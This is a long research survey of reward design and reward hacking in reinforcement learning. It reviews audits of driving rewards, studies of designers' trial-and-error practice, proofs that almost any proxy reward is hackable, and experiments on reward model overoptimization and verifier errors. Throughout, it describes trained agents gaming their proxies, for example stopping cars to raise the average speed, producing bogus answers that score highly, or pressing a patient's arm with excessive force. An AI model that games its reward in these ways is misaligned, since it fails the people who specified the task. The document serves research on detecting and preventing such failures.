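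Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue and some from respected venues in the driving field. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and asked their authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rule for ending an episode.

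They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping and that another two arguably did. The designers had rewarded behaviour such as passing other vehicles, keeping away from them and steering straight. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers in the close study. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One team did report that its shaping kept the cars from driving the best line, because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

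Nine of the ten rewards gave enough information to compare a crash with staying parked. Seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above a car that never moves. The other two passed this preference check but failed the indifference check. All nine would score driving above parking even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. That estimate is rough, because it combines police-reported collisions for the age group with a separate estimate that drinking raises the risk 37-fold, but an error there could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

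One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it. At least six of the other eight rewards still rank the crash above parking.

The audit may also have been too lenient because Knox and colleagues computed returns without discounting, while nearly all the papers used discounting in training. They note that leaving out discounting is generally considered correct for tasks that end. Suppose the 100-point trip takes 100 steps and the car crashes on step 50, with a penalty of 100. At a discount factor of 0.99, the crash has a return of −21.6 from the start of the trip. At 0.95, its return is +10.4 because the penalty comes so late. A reward can therefore pass the check without discounting but fail it under the discount factor used in training.

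These counts describe flags in one research field. Knox and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards to see whether the flaws caused crashes. The question can't be settled from the papers either, because most of the eight with shaping compared their trained policies by measures other than return, so any crashes could have come from the reward or the training. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, and suggest that designers had probably noticed any in trained agents and adjusted the rewards to remove them.

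All eight teams that described their design process chose some attributes, trained an agent, and then changed the weights or attributes until the agent behaved satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suspected that this approach was common in other fields, but they knew of no research on its consequences.

### Whether designers notice their own mistakes

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Of the 24 experienced practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. They then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld.

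The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls blocking some moves. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid hunger on as many of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One safe choice is the task's own measure of success, which gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

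The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. Passing an in-depth class on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify, so some of these "experts" may have had little practical experience. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the researchers asked for a reward that would work in any layout.

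Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to compute the optimal policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the optimal policy for the task measure. In layouts with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to equally good behaviour. When food and water were as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, therefore failed to encode the task. Two of them were:

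| Condition of the agent | Task measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Participant 25 ranked the conditions from best to worst and assigned matching numbers. The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking sounds sensible. In a rough calculation with food and water nine steps apart, the agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10. Walking to the water while hungry and thirsty loses 9, and walking back while hungry earns 2.7. The whole cycle earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way back. Constant drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 0.17 if the agent is thirsty a tenth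 of the time.

Most participants (83%) compared how good the conditions were in this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent is in each condition. Booth and colleagues concluded that this neglect was the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that condition.

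The study shows that people can train several agents and still miss an unintended optimum that exact solving finds. A 4×4 grid with two yes-or-no conditions has only 64 states, so the check would have taken little compute. But the participants had little time, and they could win a bonus for their trained agent's performance, not for a reward that encoded the task in every layout. Some may have knowingly submitted a reward that let agents learn quickly but was wrong in a few layouts. An agent trained on an invalid reward might also never have found the bad optimum.

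Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards by tuning them to one particular training setup. They trained agents on each participant's rewards using standard versions of three algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. A participant counted as having overfitted if, under at least one algorithm, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. This is a small margin, equal to four steps per 200-step episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this criterion.

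Their computer experiments give stronger evidence of overfitting. They trained agents by Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 5,196 different rewards, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger over the whole of training. Kendall's τ between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of rewards kept the same order. One reward led to 2 to 10 steps without hunger per episode at 0.99 but 43 to 51 at 0.8. Changing the learning rate had a similar effect, with a τ of 0.11.

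Changing the algorithm mattered too. Among 107 rewards that participants wrote, τ between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the first test of one of these rewards, DDQN agents averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode and A2C agents almost none. When the researchers repeated the test 30 times, the gap was smaller but still significant.

Because the scores cover all of training, they reflect how quickly an agent learned as well as what it learned. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a reward has a bad optimum in one setup and a good one in another. But it does mean that a designer who sees a trained agent behave well learns little about how the same reward will work with another algorithm or other settings. Knox and colleagues had also warned that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for testing. A loophole could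 then first appear after the designer has stopped adjusting the reward.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the preference check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and the checker ranks the same ones by their returns. The score is Kendall's τ with an adjustment for ties:

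score = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings match on five of the six possible pairs and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

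The score depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. In the earlier example of a trip of 100 steps and a crash penalty of 100, a person would rank the full trip first, parking second and the crash last. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward gives the same ranking and scores 1. At 0.95, the crash moves above parking and the score drops to 0.33. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, provided the task never ends and all the trajectories start from the same state or the same mix of states.

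Since the score counts every pair equally, a high value can hide a serious error. If a person ranks 12 trajectories, there are 66 pairs. A reward that misorders only one pair, a crash and a parked car, scores (65 − 1) ÷ 66, or 0.97. So it makes sense to look at the pairs on which the reward and the person disagree, as well as the score. The score also doesn't cover kinds of behaviour missing from the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of trajectories, which they produced by partly training agents on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. A reward can rank test cases well but fail once a policy optimizes it, which a later section covers.

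They tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners played engineers working with a domain expert, who had ranked 12 trajectories from Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards. Sometimes they saw only the numbers in each reward, sometimes also the scores, and sometimes the scores and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

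| Information about the two rewards | Share of correct choices | Workload rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their scores | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The rewards, their scores and a plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the score, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, although they had the rewards and could watch videos of the ranked trajectories. Three other participants chose correctly every time. Participants with the score took about half as long on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

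The researchers generated the ranking from the task measure instead of asking a human expert, and they used the same measure to decide which choices were correct. The results therefore show that people can make good use of a score based on a perfect ranking. If a human expert had supplied the ranking and misjudged some trajectories, the score would have reflected those mistakes.

In the 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all the participants saw each clip's new return, so they could check whether the better landing had the higher return. Six of them also saw the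 score. The participants could not train an agent while they worked on the weights.

The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. On average, agents touched down on the pad in 63% of landings when the reward's designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not (p = 0.042). This is some of the most direct evidence that checking a reward against rankings before training leads to better policies, but the groups were very small. The group without the score had five members, with a mean success rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Since success rates must be between 0 and 1, these figures are possible only if one member's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. One more good reward would have doubled the group's average.

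It is also surprising that the score helped so much, because the other group could have worked out the same number from the returns on the screen. A single total may make it easier to notice whether a change has helped. The score didn't save much work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

To avoid this manual work, Muslimani and colleagues also made a version of the score that an algorithm can maximize. For each pair, it takes tanh(α × the difference in return), which is close to 1 when the better trajectory has a much higher return and close to −1 when it has a much lower one. The average over all pairs replaces the count, and α controls how sharply the value changes. On Lunar Lander and two other control tasks, rewards learned this way led to policies at least as good as those from the usual method of learning from preferences. But once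 an algorithm has fitted a reward to a set of rankings, agreement with them is no longer an independent check, so the checker needs new rankings.

### When training an agent is the better test

Knox and colleagues also name two legitimate uses of trial and error. Designers may adjust shaping that they have defined separately from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task, not part of the task itself. They may also change the true reward if watching an agent has changed their understanding of good performance. In both cases, designers have to know which part of the reward they mean to change.

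*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods that automate trial and error in reward design, using simulated robot tasks. A language model writes several rewards as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Most of the methods ran five rounds of eight rewards, so a single search trained 40 policies.

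Designers iterate because a reward can pass the checks before training and still produce a policy that fails. In one round on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards passed these checks, which only tested whether the code ran and returned sensible values. After training, the best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

A check based on rankings did no better in this study. In some experiments, the researchers tested whether each reward gave an expert's trajectories a higher score than those of a policy that acted at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 rewards, and the researchers eventually dropped it. Almost any reward written for a task will pass this comparison. A more useful test would compare an expert with a policy that nearly succeeds, or with one that gets a high score in a way nobody wants.

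Revising rewards after training helped on some tasks. When the system was limited to 16 rewards, results on seven of the ten tasks in one robot-arm benchmark were about the same whether it wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing them all at once gave the worst results. More elaborate versions of the procedure rarely helped, as only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly improved it.

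As the policies improved, the rewards did not generally get closer to the one the benchmark's designers had written. The researchers measured this with EPIC, the distance that cancels potential shaping. On the robot-arm benchmark, the distance fell significantly between the first and last round in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. It was also almost uncorrelated with the trained policies' performance. This may be because revision mostly improved the shaping, which EPIC ignores. That would be the first of the two legitimate uses. The researchers also computed the distance only on transitions from competent policies, so it could have missed errors on other transitions, as it did with the Mirage reward.

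A search of this kind depends on the measure that picks the winning policy. Two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had completed its task and, in most cases, how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 for humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, which earned similar rewards. So the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, not the learning algorithm. The ratings are weak evidence about borderline cases because there were only two raters, both familiar with the tasks, but this matters less for clear failures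 to walk, such as hopping backwards.

Using another model as the judge didn't solve the problem. Some of the methods had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, rate frames from each policy's video. Its ratings were furthest from the benchmark score for the highest-scoring policies, where a search depends most on telling good from very good. Video also doesn't show some important outcomes. One robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. That reward already included terms for contact force, so a designer who only looked for missing attributes might have approved it. Measuring the force in a simulated run exposed the problem, and correcting the reward in response would be the second legitimate use of trial and error.

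## Why a reward that passes can still fail, 2022–2025

A reward can rank every test case correctly and still fail, because training can move a policy towards behaviour that no test case covers. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers studied how much this limits such tests, using proofs and training policies on rewards with known test scores.

### Some policy can hack almost any proxy

Skalse and colleagues, whose cleaning robot appeared at the start, define hacking through pairs of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected true return of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

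J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other reward but useless for training, so Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) proves that if policies may choose actions at random, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way. This holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A proxy that leaves out anything that affects the true ranking is therefore hackable.

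This seems to contradict the earlier example, where a proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom was safe even though the owner valued all three rooms equally. That proxy was safe because the robot always followed a fixed plan. Suppose the robot may also pick its plan at random each morning.

1. If the rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Here these are cleaning all three rooms and cleaning none.
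2. Blend the two, so that the robot cleans everything with probability b and nothing otherwise. The blend has a true return of 3b and a proxy return of 2b.
3. Take another policy, such as always cleaning just the attic and the bedroom. Its true return is 2, the same as a blend with b = 2/3. Its proxy return is also 2, the same as a blend with b = 1.
4. Choose a blend halfway between, with b = 5/6. Its true return is 2.5 and its proxy return is 1.67. Switching from this blend to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return to 2 but lowers the true return to 2, so the rewards are hackable.
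5. To avoid this, the two values of b must be equal for every policy. Every policy is then the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

This argument needs a robot that remembers its morning choice. The theorem also covers policies that choose afresh at every step, and the proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum over states and actions:

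J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × the expected discounted number of times π takes action a in state s

If a policy has some randomness in every state, small changes to its action probabilities can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree about every direction, some small change raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It changes only for more restricted sets. For any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The robot with eight fixed plans is an example. But training adjusts a neural network's probabilities in tiny steps, which is much closer to the theorem's setting.

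Unhackability is therefore too strict a requirement. It would catch every harmful flaw, but would also reject almost every proxy that anyone has trained on successfully.

### Low error on the data, high regret after training

A more modest requirement is that a learned reward should be nearly right on average. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) challenge this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle states that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The simplest case, in which a policy writes one answer and gets one reward, is enough to show why. Let D be the distribution of answers in the test data, and define

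error = average over D of |proxy reward − true reward|

regret = (best true return − true return after training) ÷ (best true return − worst true return).

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

Low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every possible answer well enough. If each answer has a probability of at least m under D, the proxy can be wrong by at most error ÷ m on any answer. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the answer that the proxy rates highest is then at most 2 × error ÷ m worse than the best one. If m is 1%, an error below 0.0005 keeps the regret below 0.1.

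For a language model, m is practically zero because there are so many possible texts. However low the checker sets the error limit, some worthless answer is rare enough that the proxy can overrate it and stay within the limit. A policy that maximizes such a proxy will always give that answer, for a regret of 1.

For example, suppose a model answers mathematics problems, and the test data are samples from the starting policy. Correct answers make up 60% of the samples, ordinary wrong answers 39%, and bogus answers with an impressive closing phrase 1%. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The learned reward differs only in giving bogus answers 2. Its average error is only 0.02. It ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 97.5% of pairs, because only one wrong answer in 40 is bogus.

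Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Training then maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy),

where KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(proxy reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this gives:

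| Penalty weight β | Correct answers | Bogus answers | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 78% | 4% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 10% | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 47% | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 71% | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 2.00 |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

The same reward helps at β = 0.5 and does harm at β = 0.25. A heavy penalty (large β) guarantees some protection, because the frequency of any kind of answer can grow by a factor of at most e^(range of the proxy reward ÷ β). At β = 1 this factor is 7.4, so bogus answers can't exceed 7.4%. At β = 0.1 it is about 485 million, so the limit gives no protection.

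Making the flaw rarer in the data helps little. If bogus answers start at 1%, they become as common as correct ones when β falls to 0.244. If they start at 0.01%, the average error is 100 times smaller, but they still become as common as correct ones when β falls to 0.115. STARC's regret bounds avoid this gap between error and regret by accounting for every possible move, which is impractical for a language model.

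### Flaws that only stronger agents find

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already shown experimentally that the outcome depends on how hard an agent optimizes. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, in which an agent controlled cars in traffic, set restrictions during a COVID outbreak, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. They then trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

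| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
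| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest abrupt change came from rewarding average speed where a side road joins a highway. Small policies merged their cars and slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the side road so that nobody on the highway had to brake. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. If one of ten cars merges and all ten drive at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If that car stays stopped and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

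A checker who trained only a small policy on this proxy would have passed it. Pan and colleagues use small and medium-sized policies as examples of acceptable behaviour, and the one for this task had a single hidden layer of four units. A trend across small policies wouldn't have given much warning either, because the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size. Leaving actions out of a small model of the environment causes the same difficulty, but here the actions were available and the weaker agent hadn't learned to use them.

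Capabilities other than size also mattered. In traffic, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same. In the COVID simulation, giving the agent better information through more testing also tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table seems to count this proxy as harmless because it classifies proxies by what happened as the policies grew. A check that varies only the agent's size can therefore miss flaws that appear with longer training.

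Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually agree would not have reliably revealed reward hacking either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, first when less than 1% of training was complete and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but still high in most cases, even where hacking occurred.

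The five failures aren't equally convincing. In the insulin task, the larger policies reduced the patient's health risk more, which many people would call a good result. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because they take the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. The experiment does show that a reward's flaws can stay hidden until the agent improves. But the researchers chose the proxies, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

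### Whether test accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers usually test a language reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks the way people do. To find out whether accuracy predicts training results, researchers need a true reward to measure the trained policy against. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a substitute, a "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement while the policy trains on a different reward model. The gold score typically rises at first and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point, like the correct answers in the example above.

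Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, then optimized an 8-billion-parameter language model against it using best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. PPO, which they ran without a drift penalty, changes the policy itself. They then measured the share of the possible gain in gold reward that each policy achieved.

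| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.66 | 0.47 |

A Kendall's τ of 0.47 means that, ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models led to the better PPO policy about 73% of the time. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between candidates, but Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes. For mathematics prompts alone, the Spearman correlation under PPO was only 0.15. Randomly reversing labels may even be a favourable case for accuracy, because it adds noise throughout the data instead of one consistent error that a policy can exploit.

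They worked out what accuracy would mean if the proxy were simply the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of a high proxy score that is real is then

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, accuracy is 75% and half of the score is real. By the same formula, the 97.5% accuracy in the bogus-answer example would mean that over 99% of the score is real. Yet maximizing that reward produces only bogus answers, because its errors aren't independent noise. Wen and colleagues also found different outcomes at similar accuracy. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n sampling became more selective, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly all proxies.

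Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They drew 1,024 answers to each problem and tracked how the proxy reward and the true reward changed as best-of-n sampling chose from more of them. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. They then measured how well 16 test designs that need less computation predicted it. For each of two policies, the table gives r², the share of the variation in the degree of overoptimization that a test accounts for.

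| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r², mathematics model | r², general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an untuned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

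The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without judging the mathematics. Accuracy can therefore be nearly worthless or quite informative, depending on the pairs in the test. With only 14 reward models, small differences between the better designs don't mean much.

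The degree of overoptimization itself predicted PPO results with an r² above 0.7. For comparison, Wen and colleagues' Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to an r² of 0.41, though the tasks and reward models differed. The benchmark design that best predicts overoptimization doesn't necessarily best predict PPO results. One design reached an r² of about 0.9 for overoptimization and 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against making a perfect match with overoptimization the goal of a benchmark.

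Both studies measured success automatically. LMArena, which runs a public site where people vote between language models, used human judgement instead. It used nine reward models to select preferred answers from 128,000 candidates, trained a copy of one language model on each selection, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Few developers can afford to do this for every candidate reward. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, and try to predict its outcome from cheaper tests.

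A reward can also fail simply because a policy learns too little from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the starting policy is likely to write. Suppose it gives gibberish −1, wrong answers 0.50 and correct answers 0.51. It ranks everything correctly, but a policy that never writes gibberish gets almost no signal. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

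(variance of the reward over the policy's own answers)^(−1/3),

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach more slowly than a very inaccurate one, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. No benchmark score that ignores the starting policy can capture this.

### Checking near the starting policy

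The proofs about hacking concern worst cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, because training may never reach the two policies that make it hackable. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue one. They suggest weighting each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

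*Correlated Proxies* rejects their definition as too restrictive and uses a reference policy as the baseline instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy can pass this test without ranking every policy correctly. The reward in the bogus-answer example still fails, because its optimal policy gives no correct answers. However, training with β = 0.5 stops far short of that optimum and raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 83%.

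So it is more useful to ask how this reward will change this policy under limited optimization. Best-of-n sampling partly answers this without any training. In the example, it picks a bogus answer whenever at least one of the n samples is bogus, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With four samples per problem, the chosen answer is bogus only 4% of the time and correct 94% of the time. With 64 samples, it is bogus 47% of the time, which a checker could not see from the average error of 0.02 alone.

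Wen and colleagues built accuracy tests from answers by the model they were going to optimize, but these tests did not consistently predict the outcome better than the original RewardBench. For PPO, comparing answers near the top of the gold ranking with answers from the middle helped more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that average rewards on held-out data hide disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, where errors affect training most. Best-of-n sampling focuses on those outputs.

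The method takes less computation than training, but still a lot. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 answers per reward model, about a tenth as many as the first DeepSeek-R1 model produced in training. The method can also miss bogus answers that the starting policy rarely produces. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,024 samples, but training could still make it common if the policy produces it later.

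*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives an exact condition for when training on a verifier starts to do harm. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Suppose the verifier accepts 61% of outputs, made up of 60% that are correct and 1% that are wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q, is then 1.6%. If acceptance rises to 62% and q rises to 3.6%, the reward goes up, but accepted correct outputs fall from 60% to 59.8% of all outputs. Whether this happens depends on the current policy, so the problem can be absent at the start of training and appear later.

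A checker can't evaluate this condition from the verifier's decisions alone. The paper proves that the full record of prompts, outputs and rewards would look the same whether every accepted output were correct or some were wrong. More samples or closer monitoring of the reward can't resolve this, so someone has to supply independent correctness labels for at least some of the accepted outputs.

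## Scoring the starting policy's own failures, 2026

Labels on the starting policy's outputs measure how often a verifier is wrong today, and they can also show which existing mistakes training will make more common. Most of the checks so far judge a reward function over all the moves in an environment or over pairs of benchmark answers. Two papers from 2026 instead examine how the reward scores behaviour the starting policy already shows, compared with what the policy would otherwise have done, and what a verifier's errors predict about training.

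### Why a behaviour grows when it scores above average

The previous section used the solution to training with a drift penalty without proving it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting policy produces output x, π(x) for the trained policy's probability, and r(x) for the reward. Training maximizes

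J(π) = average under π of [r(x) − β ln(π(x) ÷ π₀(x))].

1. Rewrite r(x) as β ln e^(r(x) ÷ β). The two terms then combine into −β times the average of ln[π(x) ÷ (π₀(x)e^(r(x) ÷ β))].
2. The quantities π₀(x)e^(r(x) ÷ β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper policy π*(x) = π₀(x)e^(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z.
3. In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. Z doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

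Now group the outputs into outcomes, such as successes and various failures. An outcome's new share is its old share times the average of e^(r ÷ β) within the outcome, divided by the average over all outputs. When β is large, meaning that optimization is weak, e^(r ÷ β) is close to 1 + r ÷ β, so

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward) ÷ β].

An outcome grows under weak optimization exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. It doesn't have to outscore the right behaviour.

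Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeds 20% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 20% of the time and achieves nothing the other 60%. The reward function gives 0.6 for success and 0.1 for achieving nothing. The table shows the result when it gives 0.5 for opening the wrong drawer, which correctly ranks that below success, and when it gives 0.7, which incorrectly ranks it above success.

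| Penalty weight β | Success (wrong drawer earns 0.5) | Wrong drawer (earns 0.5) | Success (wrong drawer earns 0.7) | Wrong drawer (earns 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% |

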